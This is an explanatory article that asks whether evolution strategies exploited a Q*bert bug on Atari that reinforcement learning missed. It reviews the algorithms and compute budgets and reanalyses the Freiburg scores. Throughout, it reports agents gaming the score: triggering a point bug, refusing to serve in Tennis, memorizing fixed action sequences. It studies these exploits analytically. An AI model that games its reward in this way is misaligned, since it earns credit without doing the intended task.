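# Evolution strategies and the Q*bert bug: did large-scale black-box search exploit Atari games more than reinforcement learning did?

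## Atari games as a test for learning algorithms

Evolution strategies are search methods that improve a neural network by adding random noise to its parameters, scoring the resulting variants and moving towards the better ones. In 2017 and 2018, several research groups used these and similarly simple search methods to train networks to play Atari video games on hundreds of processors at once. One of these groups, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter at the University of Freiburg, reported in *Back to Basics* (2018) that their search had found bugs in Q*bert, one of which gave close to a million points.

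Most researchers at the time trained such networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to individual rewards during play. One possible explanation for the Freiburg result is therefore that simple search, given enough computing power, finds flaws in a game that reinforcement learning misses. Whether this is right depends a good deal on how researchers set up the games.

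### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned its games into a common test for learning programs. The environment is built on Stella, an open-source emulator that reproduces the console's hardware in software and runs the original cartridge code on a modern computer. It sends joystick movements to the game, returns screen images and the score, and detects when the game ends. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory. The emulator can produce up to 6,000 screen images a second, a hundred times the rate of real play.

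Atari games appealed to researchers partly because other people had made them. A researcher who designs a test may unintentionally favour a particular method, but the programmers who wrote the cartridges in the 1980s had no such method in mind. They also had no reason to harden their games against a program that would play for months, and researchers inherited whatever faults the games contained.

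The network that plays is called a policy, and it maps what is on the screen to a joystick action. The full screen measures 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that processing it 60 times a second would take too much computation. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) reduced the input, and the Freiburg group used a later standard form of their routine. It first merges each frame with the one before, keeping the brighter value of every pixel, because the console drew some objects only on every other frame and the slow fade of 1970s televisions hid the flicker. It then converts the picture to grey, shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks the four most recent results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that stacking is needed because one image gives only an object's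 position, while several together give its approximate speed and direction.

The joystick has nine positions, each with or without the button pressed, which gives the policy 18 actions. The emulator holds each chosen action for four frames. In Space Invaders the usual number is three, because the lasers blink at a rate that makes them vanish from every fourth frame. With four-frame actions, a policy makes 15 decisions a second, and its four stacked images reach back about a quarter of a second. It has no access to the console's memory. This setup has hardly changed since. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels and a four-frame action.

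### Frames, steps, lives and episodes

A frame is one screen image and lasts a sixtieth of a second. A step is one decision by the policy and normally lasts four frames. Papers differ in which they count, so a careless comparison of training budgets can be wrong by a factor of four. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) converts a common time limit of 27,000 steps to 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) estimates that 200 million frames, which had become a usual training allowance, amount to about 38 days of continuous play.

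An episode is one game, from the reset of the console to its natural end, which in many games comes when the player loses the last of several lives. Researchers have disagreed about whether to use this definition during training. The DeepMind group behind the best-known Atari agent ended a training episode as soon as the agent lost one life, hoping to teach it to avoid dying, but still tested it on whole games. Machado and colleagues advised against ending training episodes at the loss of a life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let every training episode continue through all the lives, expressly so that a policy could learn strategies that span more than one. The choice matters for Q*bert because a policy cannot learn that dying on purpose raises its score if each death ends the training episode and rules out any later points.

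Results can also be counted in training runs or evaluation episodes. A training run is one complete optimization from a new random start, and the number of runs that reach a bug measures how often a method finds it. An evaluation episode is one game played by a finished policy. If thirty evaluation episodes from the same training run all use the same bug, they count as one discovery.

Evaluation episodes need some variety, but in nearly all Atari games the console starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always produces the same outcome. A program can therefore score well by memorizing a sequence without responding to the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm they called the Brute, which replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries a random change. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, while a standard reinforcement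 learning agent averaged 3,501. The experimenters then changed the emulator so that it had a one in four chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the chosen one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, and the learning agent's fell only to 3,123.

The Freiburg group used an older and milder remedy, the no-op ("no operation") start, in which each game begins with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. This changes the starting position but leaves everything after it deterministic. A policy that always takes its top-rated action, as the Freiburg policies did, can therefore play at most 31 different games, one for each possible delay. In 2017, before the Freiburg result appeared, Machado and colleagues warned that such starts do not stop a player from exploiting a bug with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. They gave Q*bert as an example, citing a personal communication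 from the researcher Ziyu Wang.

### The score as a stand-in for playing well

The reward at each moment is the change in the game's score, and researchers rank methods by the total over an episode. The score is a useful objective because almost every game keeps one, a computer can read it without understanding the game, and human players also try to raise it. Researchers can therefore train one learning algorithm on dozens of games without defining success separately for each.

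A player can still score well without playing the game as intended. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape none of their learning agents did as well as a player that did nothing, because a player that refuses to play loses no points. They also had to allow for a time limit, since a Tennis player who never serves can keep the game going forever. In other games, Machado and colleagues noted, an agent can get stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignore what people would consider the main goal. Years before the Freiburg experiment, Mnih and colleagues remarked in a 2013 paper that an earlier evolutionary method, trained repeatedly on the same deterministic sequences, had been able to exploit design flaws in several Atari games.

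Here, "exploit" means behaviour that raises the score through a flaw or loophole the designers did not intend. The term includes both refusing to serve and triggering a programming error, although these are different.

### Q*bert

Q*bert is a small orange creature that hops diagonally over a pyramid of cubes. Each landing changes a cube's colour, and the player must turn every cube a target colour. The first pyramids need one hop per cube. Later ones need two, and on some of them a further hop undoes the work. Q*bert loses a life by jumping off the edge or by touching a red or purple ball. The purple ball hatches at the bottom of the pyramid into Coily, a snake that chases him. According to the instructions for Parker Brothers' *Q-bert* (1983), the only way to get rid of Coily is to wait until he is close and then hop onto a flying disc beside the pyramid. The disc carries Q*bert back to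 the top while the snake leaps off the pyramid after him.

Those instructions are for the home version. Gottlieb released the original in arcades in 1982, and Parker Brothers published a separate program for the Atari 2600 in 1983. Researchers use the Atari program, which has different rules from the arcade game, and a bug in it may not exist in the arcade machine.

| | Arcade game, 1982 | Atari 2600 version, 1983 |
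|---|---|---|
| Changing a cube's colour | 15 or 25 points | 25 points |
| Luring Coily off the pyramid | 500 points | 500 points |
| Completing a pyramid | 1,000 points at first, rising to 5,000 | 3,100 points each time |
| Extra lives | at scores set by the machine's operator | one after the first five pyramids, then one for every four |

The Atari player begins with four lives. The manual calls each pyramid a "round" and groups four rounds into a "level", while the Freiburg paper uses "level" for a single pyramid. The bonus for completing a pyramid is worth as much as 124 colour changes, or a little more than six defeats of Coily. Under the rules as written, a player gets a high score by finishing one pyramid after another while everything on the screen speeds up. The designers wanted players to do this, so Q*bert's objective is sound in principle.

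In the 2013 experiments of Mnih and colleagues, random play earned 157 points on Q*bert, their agent averaged 1,952, and an expert human reached a median of 18,900 after about two hours of practice. They counted Q*bert among the games on which the agent remained far below human level, and attributed this to the need for long-term strategy.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

Two reinforcement learning algorithms are the main points of comparison. One is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013 and which learns action values. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward a player can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew these values could play by choosing the action with the highest one.

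It has to estimate them from experience. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$. Training then pushes the network's estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward just received plus the best value that the network assigns to the next situation. Knowledge of a reward in this way spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that led up to it. During training the agent mixes in random actions so that it keeps trying new things. At the start all its actions are random, and over the first million frames the share falls to one in ten. It also stores its recent experience and learns from random samples of it, because successive frames are too alike to be good training material on their own.

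*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) presents A3C, the asynchronous advantage actor-critic, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Its network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the future reward from the current situation. After every five actions, or at the end of an episode if that comes sooner, the algorithm adds the rewards received to the estimated value of the new situation and compares the total with its earlier estimate. If the total is higher, the actions just taken become more probable; if it is lower, they become less probable. In the Atari experiments, sixteen copies of the agent played at once on a single machine and updated one shared network.

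The symbol $\gamma$ in the formula is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The quantity that the agent maximizes is

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The A3C experiments set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99. At 15 steps a second, a reward seven seconds away then counts for a little over a third of its full value, and one half a minute away for about a hundredth. Researchers train agents on discounted rewards because this tends to give better scores in practice, but they report the undiscounted score.

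Reward clipping is a second adjustment. Some games award single points and others thousands, which makes it hard to train on all of them with the same settings. DQN's designers therefore replaced every positive reward during training with 1 and every negative one with −1. In Q*bert, gains of 25 and 500 points both become 1. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that this could hurt performance, since the agent cannot tell large rewards from small ones.

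An evolution strategy like the one used in Freiburg uses neither adjustment. It receives the total score for a game, in the game's own points, but no information about which actions earned it.

### The question and its four premises

The question is whether large-scale evolutionary search exploited a bug in Q*bert that reinforcement learning had missed, and did so because it had more computing power. The answer is yes only if four premises are all true.

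1. The search found a bug. The high score must come from a fault in the program, which an unexpected but legitimate way of playing would not be.
2. The search needed its larger budget. Runs with fewer processors, fewer frames or less time would have found the bug more rarely or not at all.
3. Reinforcement learning did not find it. This takes more than the absence of a report, because a table of average scores does not reveal how an agent earned its points.
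4. The strength of the search explains the difference. The Freiburg policies also trained on unclipped and undiscounted scores, in episodes that continued after a death, and any of these could have made the bug easier to reach or more rewarding to repeat.

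## How evolution strategies and other simple searches train a network

How a search turns scores into new networks determines whether it needs a large budget to find a bug and what happens to the bug once one network has found it. The Freiburg policies had about 1.7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a network converts a screen into an action. Training means finding good values for these parameters. A black-box search evaluates each set of values only by the network's final score.

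In 2017 and 2018, researchers applied four searches of this kind to Atari games: OpenAI ES, canonical ES, a genetic algorithm and pure random search. They differ mainly in how closely they approximate a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the score fastest. They range from OpenAI ES, which estimates a gradient explicitly, to random search, which uses nothing like one.

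Evolution strategies are much older than these experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) traces them to Ingo Rechenberg, whose simplest version has one parent and one offspring. The offspring is a copy of the parent with random noise added, and it replaces the parent only if it scores higher. The noise gets larger if more than a fifth of the offspring succeed and smaller if fewer do. Hans-Paul Schwefel extended the scheme to several parents and many offspring. Under comma selection, the next parents come only from the offspring, even if an old parent was better. Under plus selection, the old parents compete as well, so a good one can survive indefinitely.

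### OpenAI ES

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem that the game score $F(\theta)$, earned by a policy with parameters $\theta$, has no useful gradient. A tiny change to one parameter usually leaves every action, and therefore the score, unchanged. Occasionally it changes a single action, and the rest of the game unfolds differently. As the parameters vary, the score therefore stays constant over some ranges and jumps suddenly between them.

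OpenAI ES gets around this by maximizing the average score of all the policies in a cloud around $\theta$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim N(0, I)}\, F(\theta + \sigma \epsilon).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The fixed number $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all possible draws. Averaging blurs the jumps in $F$, so $J$ has a slope everywhere. That slope is

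$$\nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma \epsilon)\, \epsilon\right].$$

The formula contains no derivative of the game or of the network. The average score is a sum over all points in the cloud, with each point's score multiplied by the probability of drawing it. Moving $\theta$ changes the probabilities but not the score at each point, so only the probabilities need differentiating. For a bell curve, this produces the factor $\epsilon/\sigma$.

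In practice the algorithm draws $n$ noise vectors, plays a game with each variant, and takes a step of size $\alpha$ along the estimated slope:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\, \epsilon_i.$$

Suppose a policy has a single parameter and $\sigma$ is 0.1. One variant has noise +1 and scores 300 points, and another has noise −1 and scores 100. The estimate is $(300 - 100)/(2 \times 0.1)$, or 1,000 points per unit of the parameter, so the parameter should increase. A network with millions of parameters needs this calculation for each one, but all the calculations use the scores from the same set of games.

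The two variants in this example add opposite noise, $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, to the policy. OpenAI ES always tests variants in such pairs, a technique called mirrored sampling. The update uses the difference between their scores, so points that both variants earn cancel out. Without pairing, a variant with a positive score would move the policy towards its own noise even if it had played worse than average, and correcting the error would take many other samples.

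#### Ranking the scores

Salimans and colleagues replaced each score with its rank among all the variants of that round before putting it into the formula. They report that this limits the influence of outliers and makes the search less likely to settle early in a local optimum, which is a policy that small changes only make worse, although much better policies exist.

Using ranks instead of raw scores greatly reduces the influence of a bug that gives a million points. Suppose 797 variants score 5,000 points each and one scores a million. With raw scores, that one variant's noise would count 200 times as much as any other's. In the algorithm as Chrabaszcz and colleagues restate it, ranks run from 0 to just below 1, so the winner's weight exceeds the runner-up's by only 1/798 and makes up about a quarter of one percent of the total. Strictly speaking, a search that uses ranks no longer climbs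 the average score $J$, because ranks don't distinguish a narrow win from an enormous one.

#### Shared random numbers

The method's main technical novelty was a way of spreading the work over many processors. A computer's random numbers come from a seed, a starting number that fixes the whole sequence. If all the processors know each other's seeds, one round goes as follows:

1. Each processor generates its own noise, adds it to the current parameters and plays a game.
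2. It sends the score, a single number, to all the others.
3. Each processor regenerates everyone else's noise from the known seeds.
4. Each computes the same update and arrives at the same new policy.

The processors never have to send each other the millions of numbers in a network or gradient. To save time, each processor fills a large table with noise at the start and then reads from random positions in it.

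Salimans and colleagues measured how much adding processor cores sped up training on a simulated humanoid robot that had to learn to walk. Training took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 cores and ten minutes on 1,440 cores, a speed-up close to the eightyfold increase in cores.

#### Virtual batch normalization

Adding noise to the parameters helps only if the variants behave differently. On some Atari games, variants of DeepMind's standard network behaved almost identically. Many took the same action regardless of what was on the screen, so their scores carried almost no information.

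Salimans and colleagues solved this with virtual batch normalization. Ordinary batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and spread over a batch of examples. The virtual kind uses a batch that the experimenters choose at the start of training and keep fixed. The Freiburg group collected theirs by playing at random and saving about one screen in a hundred until they had 128. With this rescaling, an untrained network responds to small differences between images and tries a wider range of actions. Salimans and colleagues found evolution strategies brittle without it and similar changes to the networks.

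They also capped the length of training episodes, because a few very long games would have kept the other processors waiting. They adjusted the cap during training, for example to twice the average episode length. A cap like this would reduce the benefit of any exploit that depends on keeping one game going for a long time.

#### Results on 51 games

The group trained policies for 51 Atari games with the same settings. Training for each game used a billion frames, equal to more than six months of continuous play at normal speed, and took about an hour on 720 processors. The policies scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28 than the published results for A3C, the reinforcement learning agent with sixteen parallel copies.

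Scores on individual games differed much more than the totals suggest, in both directions. In Venture, the evolved policy scored 760 points and A3C scored 19. In Breakout, the evolved policy scored 9.5 and A3C scored 551.6. The comparison is also rough because the published A3C scores came from games that began at positions taken from human play, while the evolved policies' games began with up to 30 idle steps.

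OpenAI ES scored 147.5 points on Q*bert, while A3C scored 13,752. Random play had scored 157 in the 2013 experiments of Mnih and colleagues. A billion frames and 720 processors therefore did not guarantee that a simple search would learn the game, let alone find a bug in it.

### Canonical ES

Chrabaszcz and colleagues asked whether all this machinery was necessary. Their canonical ES keeps the best $\mu$ of the $\lambda$ variants in each round and moves to a weighted average of them:

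$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, \epsilon_i.$$

The noise vectors are in order of score, so $\epsilon_1$ belongs to the best variant. The weights are

$$w_i = \frac{\log(\mu + 0.5) - \log i}{\sum_{j=1}^{\mu} \left(\log(\mu + 0.5) - \log j\right)}.$$

With three parents, $\log 3.5$ is about 1.253. Subtracting the logarithms of 1, 2 and 3 gives 1.253, 0.560 and 0.154, which sum to 1.967. Dividing each by this total gives weights of about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08. The extra 0.5 in the formula keeps the last parent's weight above zero. The fourth-best variant has no influence, even if it scored only one point less than the third.

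The Freiburg group used 798 variants and 50 parents. The best variant gets a weight of about 0.08, the second 0.07, the tenth 0.03 and the fiftieth 0.0002. The top ten carry half the weight, and the 748 variants outside the top 50 carry none. The weights depend only on rank, so the best variant gets the same weight whether it wins by ten points or a million.

One lucky variant therefore moves the policy only slightly toward itself. Random noise vectors with 1.7 million entries are almost perpendicular to one another, so an average of fifty lies far from each of them. With the Freiburg weights, a single update brings the policy only about 7% closer to the winning variant. The algorithm then discards all 798 variants, including the winner, because it uses comma selection. For the policy to learn to exploit a bug, variants that trigger it have to keep appearing among the top 50, so that successive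 steps add up. This is more likely for a modest exploit that many variants can perform than for a spectacular one that almost none can.

Canonical ES still favors the best-scoring variant more than OpenAI ES does. It gives that variant 8% of the total weight, about thirty times the share it would get from OpenAI ES's ranking with the same number of variants. This ratio compares only the weights, since how far each policy moves also depends on the step size.

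The Freiburg group kept the noise table and virtual batch normalization. They left out mirrored sampling and the modern optimizer that OpenAI ES uses to convert its gradient estimate into a step. They also left out weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters to keep them from growing too large relative to the noise. At first they adjusted the size of the noise during training, as is usual in this family of algorithms. They dropped this procedure because their runs allowed at most a few thousand updates, and with so many parameters the size of the noise hardly changed in that time.

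Averaging many mediocre variants can work better than adopting the best one. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, studied this in language models with seven billion parameters, generating 30 variants per round and averaging over all of them. For most of training, all 30 variants scored worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. In so many dimensions, noise of a given size damages every variant by a similar amount, and the differences that remain still indicate which directions are better. Averaging preserves that information while the irrelevant parts of the noise largely cancel. When they instead took a short step towards the best of the 30, the model improved more slowly.

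This works when small changes to the network's parameters raise or lower its score. A bug that adds nothing to the score until a policy triggers it gives the search nothing to follow until some variant hits on it. The number of variants a search can test may matter more for finding such bugs than for ordinary improvement, although neither the 2017 nor the 2018 experiment with evolution strategies isolated that effect.

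### The genetic algorithm

In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such, Madhavan and colleagues at Uber used a genetic algorithm that did no averaging. The algorithm kept a population of a thousand networks and ran each through a full game. The 20 with the highest scores became parents. To make each new network, the algorithm copied a randomly chosen parent and added noise to every parameter, repeating this until it had a new generation of a thousand. Many genetic algorithms also combine pieces of two parents, but Such and colleagues omitted this for simplicity.

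Each new generation also included one network, the elite, copied unchanged from the previous generation. Scores from a single episode are noisy, so the ten highest scorers each played 30 more episodes, and the one with the best average became the elite.

All 20 parents have the same chance of being copied, so parent selection, like the evolution strategies, ignores how far one policy outscores another. Only the choice of the elite takes that margin into account. A policy that hit a million-point bug in just one of its 30 extra games would raise its average by more than 33,000 points, enough to make it the elite in most games. The algorithm would then preserve the whole network exactly, without blending it with 49 others. In principle, a genetic algorithm of this design is better suited than either evolution strategy to keeping a rare and fragile exploit.

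A maze experiment in the same paper gives this some support. A simulated robot, guided by a bird's-eye picture, earned more reward the closer it came to a goal, which could lead it into dead ends nearby. Neither the genetic algorithm nor OpenAI ES reached the goal when searching for reward alone. But OpenAI ES got stuck even earlier in eight of ten runs, apparently because it could not reliably steer through a narrow corridor. Such and colleagues suggest that this comes from averaging over the cloud. Even if the best variants got through, the search would not advance while most of their neighbours crashed into the walls. They investigated this difference further in a companion paper.

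This algorithm also used random seeds to store networks compactly. Each network came from a random starting network through a series of random mutations, so a list of seeds was enough to rebuild it. The Atari networks had more than four million parameters each, but each list took up only a few thousand bytes. The algorithm did not need virtual batch normalization, because its mutations already produced enough variety.

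#### Results on 13 games

Such and colleagues tested only 13 games because they lacked computing power, and Q*bert was not one of them. They picked five because OpenAI ES had done well on them, four because it had done badly, and the other four in alphabetical order. Each game got five training runs. A run's score was the average score of its best elite over 200 fresh episodes, and a game's score was the median of its five runs.

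After a billion frames per run, the genetic algorithm had the best score on three games. OpenAI ES and DQN, the agent that learns action values, also had the best score on three games each, and A3C had the best on four. With six billion frames, the genetic algorithm's score rose on every game. The group cautioned that five runs were too few to establish differences on individual games. They took their DQN and A3C scores from earlier publications, which used different training budgets and, for A3C, different starting positions.

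On the humanoid walking task, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as OpenAI ES to reach a slightly worse result, and the group could not explain why.

### Random search

The genetic algorithm's first generation consists of random networks, before any selection. On Skiing and Venture, some of these networks already beat DQN's final score. Such and colleagues therefore tested a search without evolution, which generated random networks one after another, let each play, and kept the best. It used roughly as many frames as the genetic algorithm had.

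The genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine, so selection and mutation helped. But random search outscored DQN on three games (Frostbite, Skiing and Venture), OpenAI ES on three and A3C on six.

The most striking case is Frostbite, in which the player jumps back and forth across rows of drifting ice floes to build an igloo. The player can enter the igloo and collect a large bonus only once it is complete. One random network built the igloo, went straight in, and then did it again on a harder level while also gathering food. It scored 3,620 points after less than an hour of search, whereas DQN averaged 797 after seven to ten days of training.

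The score of 3,620 comes from one episode of one exceptional policy. Such and colleagues tested whether the policy had been lucky by running it with 200 different starting delays, and its median score was still 3,170. Across the five runs, however, random search scored 1,164 on Frostbite, which also exceeds DQN's average, but by a much smaller margin.

The policy played Frostbite as the game's designers intended, without exploiting a bug. A simple search can outscore a reinforcement learning agent just because good policies are common among random networks and the agent has trouble finding them. So a search that reaches a high score that reinforcement learning missed has not necessarily exploited a flaw.

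### What "simple" and "large-scale" meant

The word "simple" described the training procedure. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a web announcement of the results, lists as advantages that the method has fewer settings to adjust and needs no backpropagation, the calculation that works backwards through a network to determine how each parameter affected the output. The networks were no simpler than those of DQN or A3C and were mostly the same.

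"Large-scale" is more ambiguous. Such and colleagues estimated the resources each method used to train on one game. In their figures, a forward pass is one calculation of an action from the screen, and a backward pass is one round of backpropagation.

| Method | Frames | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 450 million | 400 million | 7 to 10 days |
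| A3C | 1 billion | 250 million | 250 million | about 4 days |
| OpenAI ES | 1 billion | 250 million | none | about 1 hour |
| Genetic algorithm and random search | 1 billion | 250 million | none | about 1 hour, or 4 hours on one desktop |

The one-hour times are for 720 processors. The desktop was a powerful one, with four graphics cards and 48 processor cores.

OpenAI ES saw five times as many frames as DQN but made fewer passes through its network. Salimans and colleagues compared their ES policies with a version of A3C trained for one day on 320 million frames, and estimated that the two methods used about the same amount of computation. Evolution strategies ran on many processors at once, so they could play many complete games in little time. Simple search had more computing power than reinforcement learning if the measure is frames and the comparison is with DQN, but not if the measure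 is total network computation in the standard one-hour runs.

These experiments were small by the standards of 2026. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a close relative of OpenAI ES to train all the parameters of language models with up to eight billion parameters, testing only 30 variants per round. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used a form of noise that needs less computation, which let them test more than a million variants per round on a smaller model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, returned to random search. They made thousands of randomly changed versions of an already trained language model and combined the answers of the best 50 by vote. This mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation.

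Qiu and colleagues also dropped ranking. They weight each variant by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the average, which gives an extreme score more influence. The best of 30 variants would ordinarily get a weight of about 2, but one that vastly outscored the other 29 would get about 5.4.

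## The Freiburg experiment and its Q*bert scores

Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared canonical ES with OpenAI ES on eight games: Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They chose the games to cover a range of difficulty, from simple ones such as Pong and Breakout to complex ones such as Q*bert and Alien.

### Design

OpenAI had not released code for its Atari experiments, so the Freiburg group wrote its own version of OpenAI ES with advice from Tim Salimans. Both algorithms trained the same network, a version of DQN's with a smoother activation function and added normalization layers. About 95% of its 1.7 million parameters are in a single layer that connects 3,136 image features to 512 units. The parameters began as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.05, and canonical ES added noise to them with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise figure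 comes from *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games*, a 2019 Freiburg follow-up by Fuks, Awad and colleagues that reused the settings.

Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours. One processor tested the current policy, and the other 399 each ran two variants per round, 798 in total. Every variant played one game, so its rank in the round depended on a single score.

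The group labelled these runs "5 hours", because 800 processors could have done the same work in half the time. They also saved each run's policy after two hours, or after a billion frames if that came sooner, and labelled it "1 hour". This allowed a comparison with OpenAI's published one-hour results.

The group tried canonical ES with 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400 parents, doing three training runs with each number on each game. The best number varied by game, but they settled on 50 for all of them. Including three runs of OpenAI ES per game, the experiment took 168 training runs and 672,000 processor-hours, or about 77 years on a single processor. The published table of scores covers only the 24 canonical runs with 50 parents and the 24 OpenAI ES runs.

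No episode could last longer than 25,000 steps, which is 100,000 frames or just under 28 minutes of play. This cap was fixed, whereas OpenAI had adjusted its own during training. In the conference version of their paper, Chrabaszcz and colleagues name this difference as the probable main reason their OpenAI ES scores differ from the original scores. A fixed cap favours policies that do well in long games from the start. The effect varied a good deal between games and may have been large on Q*bert, where OpenAI had reported 147.5 points and the three Freiburg runs of the same algorithm reached 8,275, 1,400 and 1,250 at the one-hour mark.

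After training, each policy played 30 evaluation episodes, each beginning with up to 30 idle steps.

### The comparison across eight games

For each game, the group sorted each algorithm's three runs by average score and compared best with best, middle with middle and worst with worst, which gave 24 pairs. They used the Mann–Whitney test to check whether the scores in one set of each pair tended to be higher than those in the other. After "5 hours", canonical ES did significantly better in nine pairs and OpenAI ES in seven, and the other eight showed no significant difference.

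| Game | Canonical ES better | OpenAI ES better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam Rider | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Breakout | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pong | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Q*bert | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Seaquest | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 8 |

The group concluded that the simple algorithm is competitive with the specialized one, and the table supports that. The table is much weaker evidence about which algorithm is better at a particular game, because each test compares two finished policies and treats their 30 episodes as separate pieces of evidence. At the one-hour mark on Q*bert, for example, the best OpenAI ES policy scored 8,275 in every episode and the best canonical policy scored 8,000. The test rates this difference as significant, but it equals the points for only eleven colour changes and could easily have gone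 the other way with new training runs. If the group had instead applied the test to the averages of the training runs, three against three, no game could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, because the p-value would have been 0.1 even if all three runs of one algorithm had beaten all three of the other.

Canonical ES also improved significantly between the one-hour and five-hour marks in 16 of 24 cases. But both algorithms tended to stay at the same level for long periods, and separate runs with identical settings often ended with very different scores.

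### The Q*bert scores

The table gives the average over 30 evaluation episodes and the standard deviation between episodes. OpenAI ES here means the Freiburg version.

| | OpenAI ES, "1 hour" | Canonical ES, "1 hour" | OpenAI ES, "5 hours" | Canonical ES, "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest run | 8,275 ± 0 | 8,000 ± 0 | 12,775 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Middle run | 1,400 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
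| Lowest run | 1,250 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

The group sorted each column separately, so a row does not follow one training run over time. The top row goes from 8,000 points to 263,242, but the run that found the bug may have had any of the three scores at the one-hour mark.

The columns show that at least one canonical run got worse after the first hour. All three had scored 5,850 or more at that point, but one finished with an average of 5,137.

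The table would have attracted little notice without the top score in its last column, which is far above the other five. The other two canonical runs ended at 16,673 and 5,137, and the three OpenAI ES runs ended at between 4,300 and 12,775.

### How the average of 263,242 arose

In some episodes, the policy from that run completed the first pyramid and then triggered a bug that kept adding points without starting the next pyramid. In their February 2018 preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the policy scored close to a million points when this happened, but that 22 of the 30 evaluation episodes ended with a low score. In *meta_pop*, a copy of the experiment's code, the GitHub user liorfuks likewise reports that the bug appeared in 8 of 30 episodes, and advises anyone who wants to see it to rerun the program until it appears.

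The paper gives the average and standard deviation but not the 30 separate scores. They can be estimated by assuming that the eight episodes with the bug all scored $H$ and the other 22 all scored $L$. The average then requires

$$\frac{8H + 22L}{30} = 263{,}242,$$

and the standard deviation requires

$$(H - L)\,\frac{\sqrt{8 \times 22}}{30} = 433{,}050.$$

From the second equation, the gap between the two groups is about 979,000 points. Substituting this into the first equation gives about 981,000 points with the bug and 2,100 without it.

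The formula assumes that the group divided by 30 when calculating the standard deviation. Many researchers divide by one less than the number of observations, which here would be 29 and would change the estimates to 969,000 and 6,500. The middle run suggests that the group used 30. Q*bert points come in multiples of 25, and that run's unrounded average of 16,673.3 and standard deviation of 6.2 fit only one combination of scores, 28 episodes at 16,675 points and two at 16,650. The standard deviation of these scores is 6.2 when dividing by 30 and 6.3 when dividing by 29.

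The bug episodes probably did not all score the same, and any variation in their scores raises the estimate for the ordinary episodes. Even if the bug episodes' scores had a standard deviation of 100,000 points, the ordinary episodes would still have averaged only about 4,000. Completing one pyramid earns a bonus of 3,100 points, so the policy cannot have completed more than one or two in a typical ordinary episode.

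No episode came near the average of 263,242. The median, or middle score of the 30, falls among the 22 failures and was probably a few thousand points. The record-setting policy's median was therefore much lower than that of the middle run, which reliably scored more than 16,600, even though its average was almost 16 times as high. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, argue that researchers should report a trained agent's scores as a distribution because a single summary figure can mislead, and this policy is an extreme example.

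It also affects the count of nine wins to seven. The group chose the winner of each pair by average score and used the Mann–Whitney test only to decide whether the difference was significant. In the top Q*bert pair, OpenAI ES scored 12,775 in all 30 episodes. If the 22 ordinary canonical episodes all scored less than that, as the estimates suggest, canonical ES usually lost, and a rank-based test would have found a significant difference in favour of OpenAI ES. Counting the pair that way would make the result eight to eight.

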